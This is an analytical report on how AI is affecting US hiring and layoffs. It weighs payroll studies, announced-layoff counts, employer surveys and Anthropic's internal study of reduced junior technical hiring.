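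*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but after 2023 real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations. They concluded that companies were benefiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

The wage result is hard to reconcile with the ADP records, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure. Edlich and Slok found the largest effects among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and no significant effect among top earners. This is also odd, because highly exposed workers usually earn more than average. Something other than AI may have held back wages for the lowest-paid workers.

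Johnston and Makridis, in a study cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, even found that employment grew in sectors exposed to AI. This can happen if AI makes a sector's products better or cheaper and customers buy more of them. There can still be fewer jobs for beginners, because a growing sector can hire mainly experienced people.

Studies of the whole workforce could miss a large effect on young workers because few employees are both young and in exposed jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so young workers in exposed jobs were less than 6% of the sample. If their employment is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, total employment is only about 1% lower.

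A difference that small is easy to overlook in ADP's own totals. Employment at the firms it followed grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But over the last year of that period, employment fell by 0.2% in highly exposed occupations and rose by 0.6% in the least exposed, according to Richardson of ADP Research.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

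Exposure studies assume that AI has its effect in the occupations where it could do the most work. A more direct approach is to compare firms that have adopted AI with similar firms that haven't. Chen and Stratton did this in software and found that AI agents had no significant effect on the total number of people working at a firm.

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard used American résumés and job advertisements to study the same question for junior staff. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, the pair found that fewer people entered entry-level roles, which fits the ADP evidence that reduced hiring is responsible. Résumés can show when somebody joined or left a firm, but office workers are more likely than warehouse workers to post them online.

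In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a more sceptical conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Danish employers may respond differently from American ones, and AI has become much more capable since 2025, so their result doesn't settle what is happening at Anthropic's customers today.

Companies choose when to adopt AI, which makes all such comparisons difficult. A firm that expects weak sales may buy AI to save money and also stop recruiting. Its hiring would fall after it adopted AI, even if AI had no effect. A successful firm may have more money for both AI and new staff, which could make AI appear to increase hiring even if it had no effect. A comparison would underestimate AI's effect if firms without AI also hire less because they expect to use it soon or are losing customers to competitors that already have it.

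The ADP records don't identify individual firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states. In the states with the most Claude use per worker, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology companies and more remote workers.

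### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to invest in anything that pays off later, including hiring a graduate who needs a year of training. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet challenged the ADP study partly on these grounds in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*.

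Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates and two other possible explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed. The intervals are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95% interval |
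|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. Occupations that are sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little AI exposure, so rising rates should have hurt the comparison group more. The test's measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on a software start-up.

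Tucker gives interest rates a somewhat larger role. Monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025, or about three percentage points of the 12% decline. Tucker found no evidence that monetary policy could explain the rapid fall in hiring in the most exposed industries. Rates also peaked well before 2026, while the gap in ADP's records kept widening.

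Companies may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. The ADP records partly support this explanation. Relative to its 2018–2019 level, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the fall had erased the earlier gain by November 2022. The further drop of about 17 points took employment below its 2018–2019 level.

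A correction should have ended once employment returned to normal, unless companies overshot. By the end of 2025, everyone who was 22 or older in 2021 had also left the 22-to-25 age group. Companies might still have too many 27-year-olds and so recruit fewer graduates, but this explanation becomes less convincing as the years pass.

The technology industry, the obvious place to look for over-hiring, also faced a tax change. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. Previously, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only part of those salaries that year, so it could owe tax even though it had spent everything it earned. This gave software companies a reason to hire fewer programmers.

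Over-hiring in technology and the tax change may help explain the weak market for programmers, but they don't explain a similar decline in other exposed occupations, such as customer service. Removing computer occupations barely changed the ADP estimate of the gap, and removing technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as a cause of the decline in junior hiring. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues, so a company whose staff mostly work from home may prefer people who already know the job. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring seemed to start falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests another cause. If that timing is right, AI can't have started the decline, though it could still be a reason the decline continued.

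In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found a much larger reduction using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to copy their method with ADP's payroll records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the results differ because the data differ. Remote work remains a plausible partial cause until someone explains the discrepancy.

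Adjusting for education reduces the estimate most, roughly halving it to 9.1 points. Among firms that the economists followed only from 2021, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, a difference that chance could explain. Occupations that require a degree may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of recent graduates' education.

But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Accountants need a degree because their work relies on textbook knowledge, which language models are good at using. If AI reduces demand for junior accountants, comparing accounting only with other graduate occupations would hide some of the fall, because most of those occupations are exposed to AI too.

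The economists found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose in the least exposed. Problems at universities can't easily explain that. The true effect of AI on young workers could be well below 18 points, but the evidence against any effect is weaker than the adjusted figures alone suggest.

### Hiring, resignations and layoffs nationwide

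Employers across the country have been hiring slowly and laying off few people, whether or not their work involves AI. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, gives the official rates for October 2026. For every 1,000 existing jobs that month, employers hired 34 people and laid off or dismissed 10, while 21 people resigned. The rate of layoffs and dismissals is close to a historic low. It includes people dismissed for misconduct, so the rate of layoffs alone is even lower.

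Resignations of 2.1% a month add up to about 25% a year, twice the rate in the earlier example of a company with 1,000 employees. The average company can therefore shrink quite quickly by not replacing people who leave, though turnover is probably lower in well-paid office jobs than in restaurants and shops. The resignation rate fell slightly in October, which makes it a little harder for employers to shrink without layoffs.

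The job market was weaker in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the government also reduced its estimates for September and October by 78,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had already been shrinking for a year. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so low unemployment is weaker evidence of a healthy job market than it seems.

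A general hiring slowdown could hurt young people in exposed jobs even if AI played no part. Companies that stop recruiting can keep their existing staff while taking on no new graduates. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers enter the labour market at 22 or later. The same hiring freeze would therefore reduce the number of 22-to-25-year-olds more in accountancy than in construction, where many people start at 18.

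William Rodgers and Alice Louise Kassens argue for this explanation in *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, a series for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. According to CIO Dive, they combined household surveys, official hiring data and job advertisements. They used the advertisements to find jobs that require AI skills. This shows how the content of work is changing, but not whether companies are using AI to replace people.

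The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to the low hiring rate and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. These industries employ about 5.6% of workers and 9.9% of those with a college education, so even severe cuts there would affect only a minority of graduates. But many exposed jobs are in other industries. A customer-service agent at a bank, for example, is highly exposed.

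Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that hiring has slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages and levels of exposure to AI, but they found that exposed firms' recruitment of young people had fallen further than a general slowdown would predict. A similar gap appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the usual age of entry differs less between exposed and unexposed occupations. The slowdown probably explains some of the fall, and AI or something closely related to it probably contributes to the rest.

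In the interviews, Anthropic's customers reported hiring less at a time when many employers were hiring less anyway. National data support the customers' account best for junior office jobs and offer little evidence that AI has reduced hiring overall.

Recent data on job openings suggest the opposite. According to Irwin, openings rose by 214,000 in October, with increases of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. Outside those two highly exposed sectors, openings fell by 56,000. But one month of data is weak evidence, and the overall hiring rate did not rise.

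The claim about layoffs also fits the national figures, but a small number of AI layoffs would be hard to see in them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in February. If AI had caused 20,000 of them, they would make up just over 1% of the total, a share small enough for ordinary monthly variation to hide.

Benjamin Hyman and colleagues at the California Policy Lab studied California claims for unemployment insurance, which is generally for people who lost a job through no fault of their own. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the study found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI had higher layoff rates. California has an unusually large technology industry, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But claims come much closer to measuring layoffs than total departures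 or the unemployment rate do, and this is the clearest evidence so far that AI may affect layoffs as well as hiring.

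## Do other employers report the same, or are they announcing AI layoffs?

Some employers are announcing large job cuts and naming AI as the reason. In the first 11 months of 2026, US-based companies attributed 142,393 planned cuts to AI, about a fifth of all the cuts they announced. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of announced cuts. In Anthropic's interviews, two of 58 companies described an AI layoff. The two results seem hard to reconcile, but Challenger's count includes plans that may never lead to a layoff and relies on each company's own explanation.

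### Block and the Challenger count

The payments company Block cited AI when it cut its workforce from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 in February 2026. None of the published accounts of Anthropic's interviews describes layoffs on this scale, and one such company can remove more jobs than hundreds of firms that each hire a few fewer people.

Block is not the only company announcing AI layoffs. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of Challenger's latest figures, also names the technology companies Snap and Atlassian. The table combines those figures with Challenger's totals from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) and earlier counts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), BenefitsPRO (2025) and the exchange operator CME Group (2026). The October figure for AI is from Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff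 math* (2026).

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of the total quadrupled in a year, partly because other cuts fell. Government cuts dropped by 92% to 23,794, which implies that they were close to 300,000 in the same months of 2025. Without government cuts in either year, AI's share rose from about 6% to 21%. The number of cuts attributed to AI also rose by 160%.

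AI is still not the most common reason employers give for job cuts. They had attributed 130,531 cuts to market and economic conditions by the end of October, and adding a third of November's cuts would bring that total to about 155,000.

The monthly figures swing too much to be a good guide to what AI can do. They fell sharply between May and October and rose again in November, but AI's abilities didn't follow that pattern. A few large announcements can make up most of a month's total, and much of November's probably came from Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, which said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

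Challenger's published summary doesn't give a number for Procter & Gamble. But consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. If the company's plan accounted for 14,000 cuts, and Challenger attributed them all to AI, they would make up two-thirds of the month's AI total.

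Announced cuts are also a small part of all job losses. They have averaged about 63,000 a month this year, including about 13,000 attributed to AI. Those 13,000 equal less than 1% of the 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in February. The year's total of AI-attributed cuts could come from 142 companies cutting 1,000 jobs each. The number of AI cuts can therefore be large even if very few companies are making them, as Anthropic's interviews suggest.

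### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Challenger's equivalent total from 2023 to October 2026 is about 193,000. Both counts rely on companies' public statements, so their similarity shows only that the counting is fairly consistent. If companies exaggerate AI's role, both totals will be too high.

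Counts of AI layoffs depend heavily on what the compiler includes. A third count, Duarte's (2025) *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, put the number of employees affected in 2026 at more than 170,000 by early October, compared with Challenger's count of about 120,000 by the end of September. Duarte's list, which is regularly updated on the commercial site Programs.com, draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports, and includes any cut for which a company directly named AI or automation as a driver.

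Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink through attrition. That omits nearly everything Anthropic's customers described.

Goldman also modelled AI's overall effect on employment and estimated, as of June, that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month. Subtracting announced layoffs from this estimate can't show how much of the loss came from reduced hiring, because some of the cuts Challenger counts are abroad or years away. The long-run average of 5,000 announced layoffs would leave more than half of the loss to reduced hiring, but Challenger's AI count has averaged 13,000 a month in 2026, which is more than the entire estimated loss.

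Dong and Briggs also estimate that construction jobs connected with data centres have grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the normal construction trend would predict. These gains make AI's effect on total employment look less alarming, but a laid-off marketing manager is unlikely to become an electrician, and the building work ends when the data centre is finished.

### Announced cuts that may not become layoffs

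According to the trade publication Recruiting News Network, most of the job cuts in Challenger's count haven't happened when companies announce them, and multinational companies' totals include jobs overseas. CME Group also warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs due soon from those planned for later.

Procter & Gamble might be able to meet either end of its target through attrition, without laying anyone off. If 6% of its product-supply staff left each year and it replaced none of them, that workforce would be 22% smaller after four years. If 9% left each year, it would be 31% smaller. The company might still end up with too many people at one factory and too few at another. Challenger would have recorded job cuts, but a manager could truthfully tell an interviewer that AI had reduced hiring and caused no layoffs.

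Claims for unemployment benefits show little sign of a wave of layoffs. They fell to 181,000, the lowest level since 1969, around the time Challenger reported the November jump, according to *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), a report by the investment site 24/7 Wall St.

This is good evidence against widespread layoffs, but weaker evidence against AI layoffs on the scale companies have announced. If all 38,579 people in May's AI count had lost their jobs and claimed benefits over the following three months, they would have added about 3,000 claims a week, less than 2% of the present level. The increase could be even smaller, because some announced cuts are abroad and people with generous severance may wait before claiming.

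Advance notices of layoffs describe more immediate plans than a target for 2030, and they refer to particular workplaces and dates. Federal law requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closings, and some states have stricter rules. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, found that employers had notified the authorities of just over 4,000 job losses for that month. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream and the cable company Comcast accounted for 3,221 of them. The real number of layoffs is far higher, because many smaller layoffs don't require a notice.

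### Whether AI is the real reason

A company can cut jobs to pay for AI without having AI do the work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. Lichtenberg reports that companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. For example, a company that lays off 500 people who each cost $200,000 a year frees $100 million a year for computing.

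In that case AI has caused the layoffs, but it hasn't made the workers unnecessary. The company may finish fewer projects or ask the remaining staff to work harder. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who has lost a job, but it affects whether layoffs continue. Cuts made to pay for computers should slow when spending levels off, while cuts made because AI can do the work could go on as AI improves.

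This explanation fits the technology industry best. Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of the year, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier, while the largest were spending heavily on data centres. The explanation fits Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate less well, since neither is building AI infrastructure on a similar scale.

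Block is a better example of possible over-hiring. Its annual reports show about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023. The February cut took it back to roughly its size in late 2020. The size of the cut doesn't show how much of it corrected over-hiring and how much was due to AI.

AI may still play a role in layoffs at companies that over-hired. A company may tolerate surplus staff for years, then look closely at what everyone does when a new tool arrives. Without the tool, it might have waited for a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, which is consistent with Jaimovich and Siu's research on routine jobs.

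That history also makes it hard to assign each cut to a single cause. Andy Challenger attributed the November increase both to economic conditions and to companies reorganising around AI and automation. When both contribute to a cut, the count overstates AI's part if the company names only AI, and omits it if the company names only the economy.

Executives may also prefer to attribute layoffs to AI because shareholders would rather hear that technology has replaced workers than that the company has lost customers. Among information-technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, more than half of those that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together on their earnings calls. 24/7 Wall St. told shareholders that AI, as well as being an expense, had become a way to raise profit margins in older industries.

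In October, companies named AI as the reason for only 3% of announced cuts, though they presumably still wanted to impress shareholders. That motive probably affects the wording of many announcements, but it doesn't easily explain why the total attributed to AI rises and falls so much. Naming AI may also frighten the remaining staff and attract politicians' attention, so some employers may describe AI cuts as restructuring, which would make the count too low.

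In March 2025, New York State added a question about automation to the form companies use to give notice of layoffs. In the first months, no employer ticked the box. This supports the view that companies talk about AI more readily when it helps their share price, since they have no chance to impress investors on a state form. But employers may also have left the box blank because they feared publicity or legal trouble, or because they decided AI was only one cause among several.

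Some evidence suggests that companies have a basis for citing AI. Goldman's economists find weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, all areas where AI can do much of the work. Outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more have had weaker payroll growth, a relationship the bank considers statistically significant. But the weakness could reflect reduced hiring as much as layoffs, and industries that adopt AI quickly may be struggling for other reasons.

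In a report from The Hill, reprinted by Inland News Today as *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger says that consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI too, and that they connect it with long-term plans for how people will do the work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on record and slightly more than in November 2008. These companies have less reason than a software developer to advertise AI, since they don't sell it.

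The details of a plan can help distinguish a real change from a fashionable explanation. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, that a plan should name the work AI will change. Someone can check a statement like "We will need 60 fewer claims handlers because the system now reads medical reports" a year later, but not one like "AI lets us operate with a leaner organisation". Procter & Gamble's plan at least names a department and a date, though a cut of 20–30% in four years could have several causes.

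### Companies that changed their minds

If a company lays people off because of AI and soon hires replacements, it probably overestimated what AI could do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 after introducing an AI system to answer calls. In August it reversed the decision, apologised and admitted that the jobs were not redundant. The finance workers' union said calls had been increasing and the bank had needed overtime to handle them.

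Klarna, the Swedish payments company, had shrunk mainly by not replacing people who left, while its chief executive praised what AI could do in customer service. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again because quality had suffered. Reduced hiring can be a mistake too, but it is easier to correct than layoffs because the company has paid no severance and made no public promise to do without the staff.

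Neither reversal proves that the original explanation was dishonest, since managers may have sincerely believed in a tool that later fell short. Two well-known cases are also little evidence of how often companies reverse AI cuts, because a company that quietly refills jobs rarely announces it. A useful estimate would require following every company that announced AI cuts and checking, perhaps two years later, whether it had filled similar jobs, including with contractors or staff abroad.

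### Employers who describe reduced hiring

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, has said publicly what many of Anthropic's customers said anonymously. Its finance chief told investors in October that efficiency gains mean "we're able to not hire ..." (quoted in Neely). In early December, *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the company had gone further and reduced its headcount.

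Both statements can be true without a layoff if the company hired fewer people than left. But ServiceNow sells AI agents, so it has the same commercial interest as Anthropic in describing AI as a substitute for hiring. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, also predicts that there will soon be 2.5 agents for every human.

Surveys are a better guide to ordinary employers because they include companies that have nothing to announce. In August 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked businesses in New York State and nearby areas how AI had affected their workforce over the previous six months. Among service firms that answered, AI had led 1% to lay people off and 12% to hire fewer people.

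The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers the whole country, but its regular question about AI is only whether a business uses it. In Goldman's latest reading, 25% of workplaces do. The bureau broadened the question in November 2025 to cover AI "in any business function", so part of the increase since earlier surveys comes from the new wording.

| Source | Date | What employers described | AI layoffs | Less hiring because of AI |
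|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic interviews | 2026 | Effects of AI on their company | 3% | about two-thirds |
| New York Fed, service firms | August 2025 | Effects of AI over the past six months | 1% | 12% |
| Census Bureau | Late 2026 | Use of AI "in any business function" | n/a | n/a |

The New York Fed's survey, like Anthropic's study, found that reduced hiring was more common than layoffs. Twelve times as many firms reported less hiring as reported layoffs, compared with about 20 times as many in Anthropic's study. The shares of firms reporting these changes are very different, however, partly because Anthropic interviewed only its own customers. AI also improved a great deal between the Fed's survey in August 2025 and Anthropic's interviews. In addition, the Fed asked about a six-month period, while Anthropic asked about a company's whole experience of AI, which can include more changes.

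The share of service firms reporting AI layoffs in the survey fell from 10% to 1% in a year, and the 1% could partly reflect which firms replied. Many of the firms also expected to make more layoffs in the next six months than they had in the previous six. If the figure returned to 10% in a new survey, layoffs would look much less rare, though they might still be less common than reduced hiring.

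Differences in company size help explain why surveys and announcements seem to disagree. More than half of American workplaces with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, compared with 28% of all workplaces. Large companies' job cuts are also the ones that make the news. If a state's biggest employer cuts 5,000 jobs, the results of a survey that counts every business equally will hardly change. Challenger's count of announced job cuts, meanwhile, is little affected when 5,000 small firms each decide against hiring one person.

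Employers' announced hiring plans were up 36% for the year, according to Challenger, but this can be consistent with the reports of reduced hiring. The figure covers only employers that publicise their plans. A firm may also hire more people than last year but fewer than it would have without AI. For example, it might plan 1,300 hires after making 1,000 last year, when it would otherwise have needed 1,600.

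Goldman forecasts another year of little hiring and few layoffs, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But the bank regards the layoffs as delayed, because Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace one worker in 11.

### What official reporting would add

Companies currently choose whether to mention AI when they cut jobs, and almost none have to mention the people they didn't hire. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor on how AI affects their workforce. The department would publish the results.

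The bill covers jobs that employers decide not to fill because of AI, as well as layoffs, new hires and retraining. This makes it much more useful for testing Anthropic's claim than a count of layoffs alone. Researchers could directly compare AI layoffs with unfilled jobs for the first time, and see whether companies moved from one to the other as the economy weakened.

Jobs that a growing company never creates would be the hardest to count, as they were in the interviews. Suppose a law firm with 100 paralegals gains a third more work and hires nobody. It might say that AI had replaced 33 future paralegals, or that it had left no posts unfilled, because the 33 extra posts never existed. Most of the reductions in Anthropic's study were of this kind, so an official count could miss the majority.

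Companies would also still have to decide whether AI was the cause. A legal duty to report might discourage executives' looser claims to investors, but it could also encourage lawyers to find another explanation, as may have happened with New York's form. The department could reduce this problem by collecting facts that need less judgement, such as the number of hires, resignations and layoffs in each occupation and the date the company began using AI for that work. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect by comparing companies, without relying on each company's opinion of why it cut or kept jobs.

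Any bill from the present Congress that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

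## What does reduced hiring mean for people starting a career?

Most professions train their future experts in entry-level jobs, so a fall in junior hiring can do harm years later. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's own, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026, while the company roughly tripled in size. If many employers do the same, graduates will struggle to get a first job, and companies may later run short of experienced people unless beginners find another way to learn.

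### Junior hiring at Anthropic

For their October study of their own employer, Wilmers and colleagues had records that no outsider could see. They combined employment data with logs of AI use, staff calendars, a staff survey, interviewers' score cards and 17 interviews with employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary, reports that juniors also fell from 21% to 14% of existing technical staff. By June 2026, junior roles made up 6% of the technical jobs Anthropic advertised. Advertisements come before hires, so the junior share of hires may fall below 9%.

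"Junior" means a low grade on the company's scale, not a young age, so a 35-year-old changing careers could count as junior and a very capable 24-year-old might not.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires. Suppose Anthropic hired 100 technical people over a few months in early 2025, 27 of them junior. If it hired 200 in a similar period a year later, 9% would be 18 juniors, a third fewer. If it hired 300, the number would still be 27. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms. Unless technical hiring at least tripled, Anthropic was hiring fewer juniors than before.

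The number of juniors employed in technical jobs almost certainly rose, because the workforce tripled while technical departments' share of it fell only from 61% to 56%. If Anthropic had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 employees, its junior technical staff would have increased from about 128 to 235.

Anthropic could therefore employ more junior engineers than ever and still hire fewer than it would have without AI. If juniors had remained at 27% of hires instead of falling to 9%, 300 technical hires would have included 54 more juniors (81 instead of 27). Some of the work those 54 would have done may have moved to other departments. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026), the company attributed the smaller technical share partly to the normal growth of its business departments and partly to coding tools that let non-technical staff build their own software.

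### How much of the change AI explains

Managers at Anthropic name AI as a cause of reduced junior hiring. The core technical teams, which used Claude most, began talking about needing fewer juniors in January 2026. They had found they could leave more and more of their coding and bug-hunting to Claude. One employee said the kind of performance engineer they wanted had changed practically overnight. By April, engineering and research teams had made hiring junior technical staff a lower priority.

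In a survey that month, most managers said AI had changed the skills they were hiring for. Roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said they had cut back on hiring as a result. Even at a company that has reorganised itself around AI, most managers in these two groups did not report hiring less. If Anthropic had been one of the 58 companies in *Working with AI*, a single interview could have classified it as having reduced hiring or not, depending on which manager answered.

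Growth could also have lowered the junior share. A company that triples in a year needs experienced people to lead new teams, and a famous one can easily attract them. But juniors stayed at about a quarter of both hires and staff in Anthropic's non-technical departments, where growth should have had a similar effect. This is fairly good evidence that something specific to technical work was responsible.

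The number of junior office jobs could fall even while their share stayed stable, if AI reduced the need for staff at every level. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Anthropic kept its administrative staff small by using AI assistants, automated reviews and outsourcing. One administrative assistant built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, work a company might otherwise give a new recruit.

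Wilmers and colleagues also compared roles within the company. The number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. AI may have replaced junior staff, but the causation could also be reversed, because a team of senior engineers probably gives Claude harder tasks than a team of beginners does.

In their most careful attempt to separate the effects of AI from those of growth, they tracked the output of 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Like Chen and Stratton, who studied firms, they compared the change in adopters' output with the change among non-adopters over the same months.

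The adopters' output rose sharply, and code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reversed within 90 days than code the same engineers wrote themselves. However, the engineers chose when to adopt the tools, and the most enthusiastic may have been about to become more productive anyway, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge.

The comparison also measures code output rather than hiring. An engineer who writes twice as much code could make a junior unnecessary, or could create enough new work to justify hiring one. The evidence linking higher output to fewer juniors therefore comes mainly from what the managers said. AI probably caused part of the fall, because the managers' accounts agree with the difference between technical and non-technical departments, but the study can't establish how much.

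Anthropic has given employees shares, set up an early-warning system for jobs at risk and tried to move affected staff into other roles. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner, none of these measures "directly address the slowdown in junior hires". The measures protect existing employees, so Wilmers and colleagues also call for government help with retraining and income.

### The critics and the case for caution

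Researchers criticised the study in the Guardian on 23 October. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, but a company interested only in its share price would probably not have volunteered that it had no remedy for the fall in junior hiring. A more practical problem is that outsiders cannot repeat the calculations, because Anthropic published charts and totals without the underlying data.

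Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University questioned the wider story about AI and jobs. Frank's research, still in peer review, found that job markets exposed to AI had deteriorated before ChatGPT appeared. Frank also mentioned companies correcting their pandemic hiring, and "AI-washing", where managers credit AI with cuts they might have made anyway.

The first two explanations don't fit Anthropic well. It was about five years old and still growing fast, so it had no obvious surplus of staff from the pandemic, and its junior share fell years after ChatGPT's release. AI-washing is easier to imagine, because managers may simply prefer experienced colleagues and cite AI to justify asking for them.

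Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected to the study's description of human attention as a "bottleneck". Hochstein (2026) made the related point in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If idle agents cost the company little, it has less need for senior people who can direct many of them at once.

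Bias aside, Anthropic is an unusual employer. In its fifth year, it earned two to four times as much per employee as Google and Meta did at the same age, so it can afford to hire experienced people. Its co-founder Jack Clark said it was hiring more of them because "the returns on intuition" had grown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. An experienced researcher once needed a large team to run experiments. Claude can now do much of that work, but a trucking company has few jobs like the researcher's.

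Still, other companies show parts of the same pattern. The consultancy PwC found that headcount grew faster at companies that use AI heavily than at those least exposed to it, along with a shift towards senior staff (Fortune, 2026). As at Anthropic, the number of junior jobs at such companies could rise even as they become a smaller share of all jobs there.

Big technology companies are also hiring fewer new graduates. Fortune (2025) cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that new graduates fell from 15% of hires before the pandemic to 7%, and that the 15 largest companies hired less than half as many as in 2019. The two figures are consistent if total hiring stayed the same, since a fall from 15% to 7% would then mean 53% fewer graduates. Much of that decline probably predates AI agents, though, and they can't have caused all of it.

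### Two companies that lost junior work

Baker also called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer beginners while handing software development to AI. Two of the 58 companies in *Working with AI* show the problem and one possible response.

One company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's data themselves. Analysts write these queries in SQL, a database language. An executive can instead ask in ordinary English how many customers renewed last month and get the answer in seconds.

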